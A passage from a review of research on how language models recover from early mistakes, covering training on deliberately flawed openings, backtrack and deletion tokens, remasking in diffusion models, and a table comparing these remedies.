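In *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on a mixture of clean and deliberately flawed openings. GPT-4o-mini wrote a flawed first step for each problem, such as a formula for a polygon's angles with the fraction upside down.

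On 100 test problems with flawed openings, this model got 24 right, the untrained model got 20, and a model trained only on clean problems got 19. On clean problems, both trained models scored 41 percent and the untrained model scored 31, so training on mistakes didn't visibly reduce accuracy there. But with only 100 problems, each score for flawed openings has a standard error of about four points, so the five-point lead over the model trained on clean problems could be chance. The paper also suggests that training only on clean problems makes models more vulnerable to flawed openings, but its evidence is a difference of one problem.

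### Models that can revise

A backtrack token lets a model mark its own mistake. *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025) builds training examples from a correct partial solution, a wrong next step and a token that means "go back". The model should learn from these to recognise the wrong step and return to the point before it. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* deletes only a chosen number of tokens. This preserves more text than a complete reset, which needlessly discards earlier text when a safety problem comes late in an answer. If the mistake is in the first few tokens, either method would have to delete nearly everything.

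A model that can delete tokens may still leave errors in place. *Reviser* (2026) tested models that can erase tokens by planting stray tokens from nearby text. The models deleted 80 to 82 percent of them when the same token also appeared just to the left, but only 30 to 32 percent otherwise. In ordinary use, they mostly deleted tokens that another language model considered very unlikely, with a median probability of 0.2 percent. The paper calls this "local clean-up rather than evidence of better text". A false verdict such as "No" can be highly probable, so a model that removes unlikely tokens would probably leave it in place.

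Early mistakes are hard to revise in standard diffusion language models, according to *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), even though these models seem better suited to revision because they don't write from left to right. They start with a row of blanks, called masks, and fill in several at a time, using the words already placed on both sides. In the standard design, a position stays fixed once it is filled. An early mistake here is one made early in this process, anywhere in the text.

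The usual remedy is to mask some filled positions again. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) points out that doing this at random often removes correct words. If 5 of 100 tokens are wrong, masking 10 at random removes 0.5 wrong tokens and 9.5 correct ones on average. If the 10 are instead chosen so that 30 percent of them are wrong, masking them removes three wrong tokens and seven correct ones. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) argues that choosing suspicious tokens beats random choice whenever the detector is better than chance. But the model's own confidence is a poor detector, because standard training grades its predictions only at masked positions.

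Several projects therefore train the detector as well. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Settle Too Early*, train a model called RemeDi to score its confidence in each token and mask the doubtful ones again. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) trains one model both to fill blanks and to correct completed text. The model in *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) can replace a wrong token without masking it first. *Saber* (2025) addresses a narrower problem, errors that arise when a model fills many blanks at once, by rechecking the tokens that fit worst with the words added since.

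These designs show that models can revise their output, but not that revision repairs a wrong early commitment. RemeDi achieved the best results among open-source diffusion models on several benchmarks, but a benchmark score doesn't measure which mistakes the model fixed. A direct test would give a model the false verdict that a prime number is "not prime", along with a false factorisation supporting it, and check whether the model revised both. Methods that look for tokens that don't fit the surrounding text could easily miss this error, because the two false statements are consistent with each other.

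The table compares the remedies by what they cost and where they are weakest.

| Remedy | Training needed | Extra computation when answering | Tested on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering | No | Reasoning tokens | Primes, senators, flights | The mistake can move into the reasoning |
| Cutting before the mistake | A separate predictor | 31% more tokens | Mathematics, science | A misplaced cut discards good work |
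| LeaP | Optional | Many attempts at once | Mathematics, science | Small gain over an ordinary vote |
| Prefix consistency | No | About 25% more per attempt, but fewer attempts | Mathematics, science | Shared early mistakes survive |
| SCoRe | Yes | A second answer | Mathematics, programming | Works only after a finished answer |
| Pretraining on corrected mistakes | Yes, from the start | The corrections themselves | Artificial mathematics problems | Hard to add later |
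| Failure-prefix conditioning | Yes | None required | Mathematics, one small model | Less benefit from correct openings |
| Training on planted flaws | Yes | None required | 100 mathematics problems | The gain may be chance |
| Backtrack or delete tokens | Yes | Rewriting deleted text | Safety, text continuation | Plausible mistakes are hard to detect |
| Revisable diffusion models | Usually | Extra revision steps | General benchmarks | Repair of early commitments unproven |
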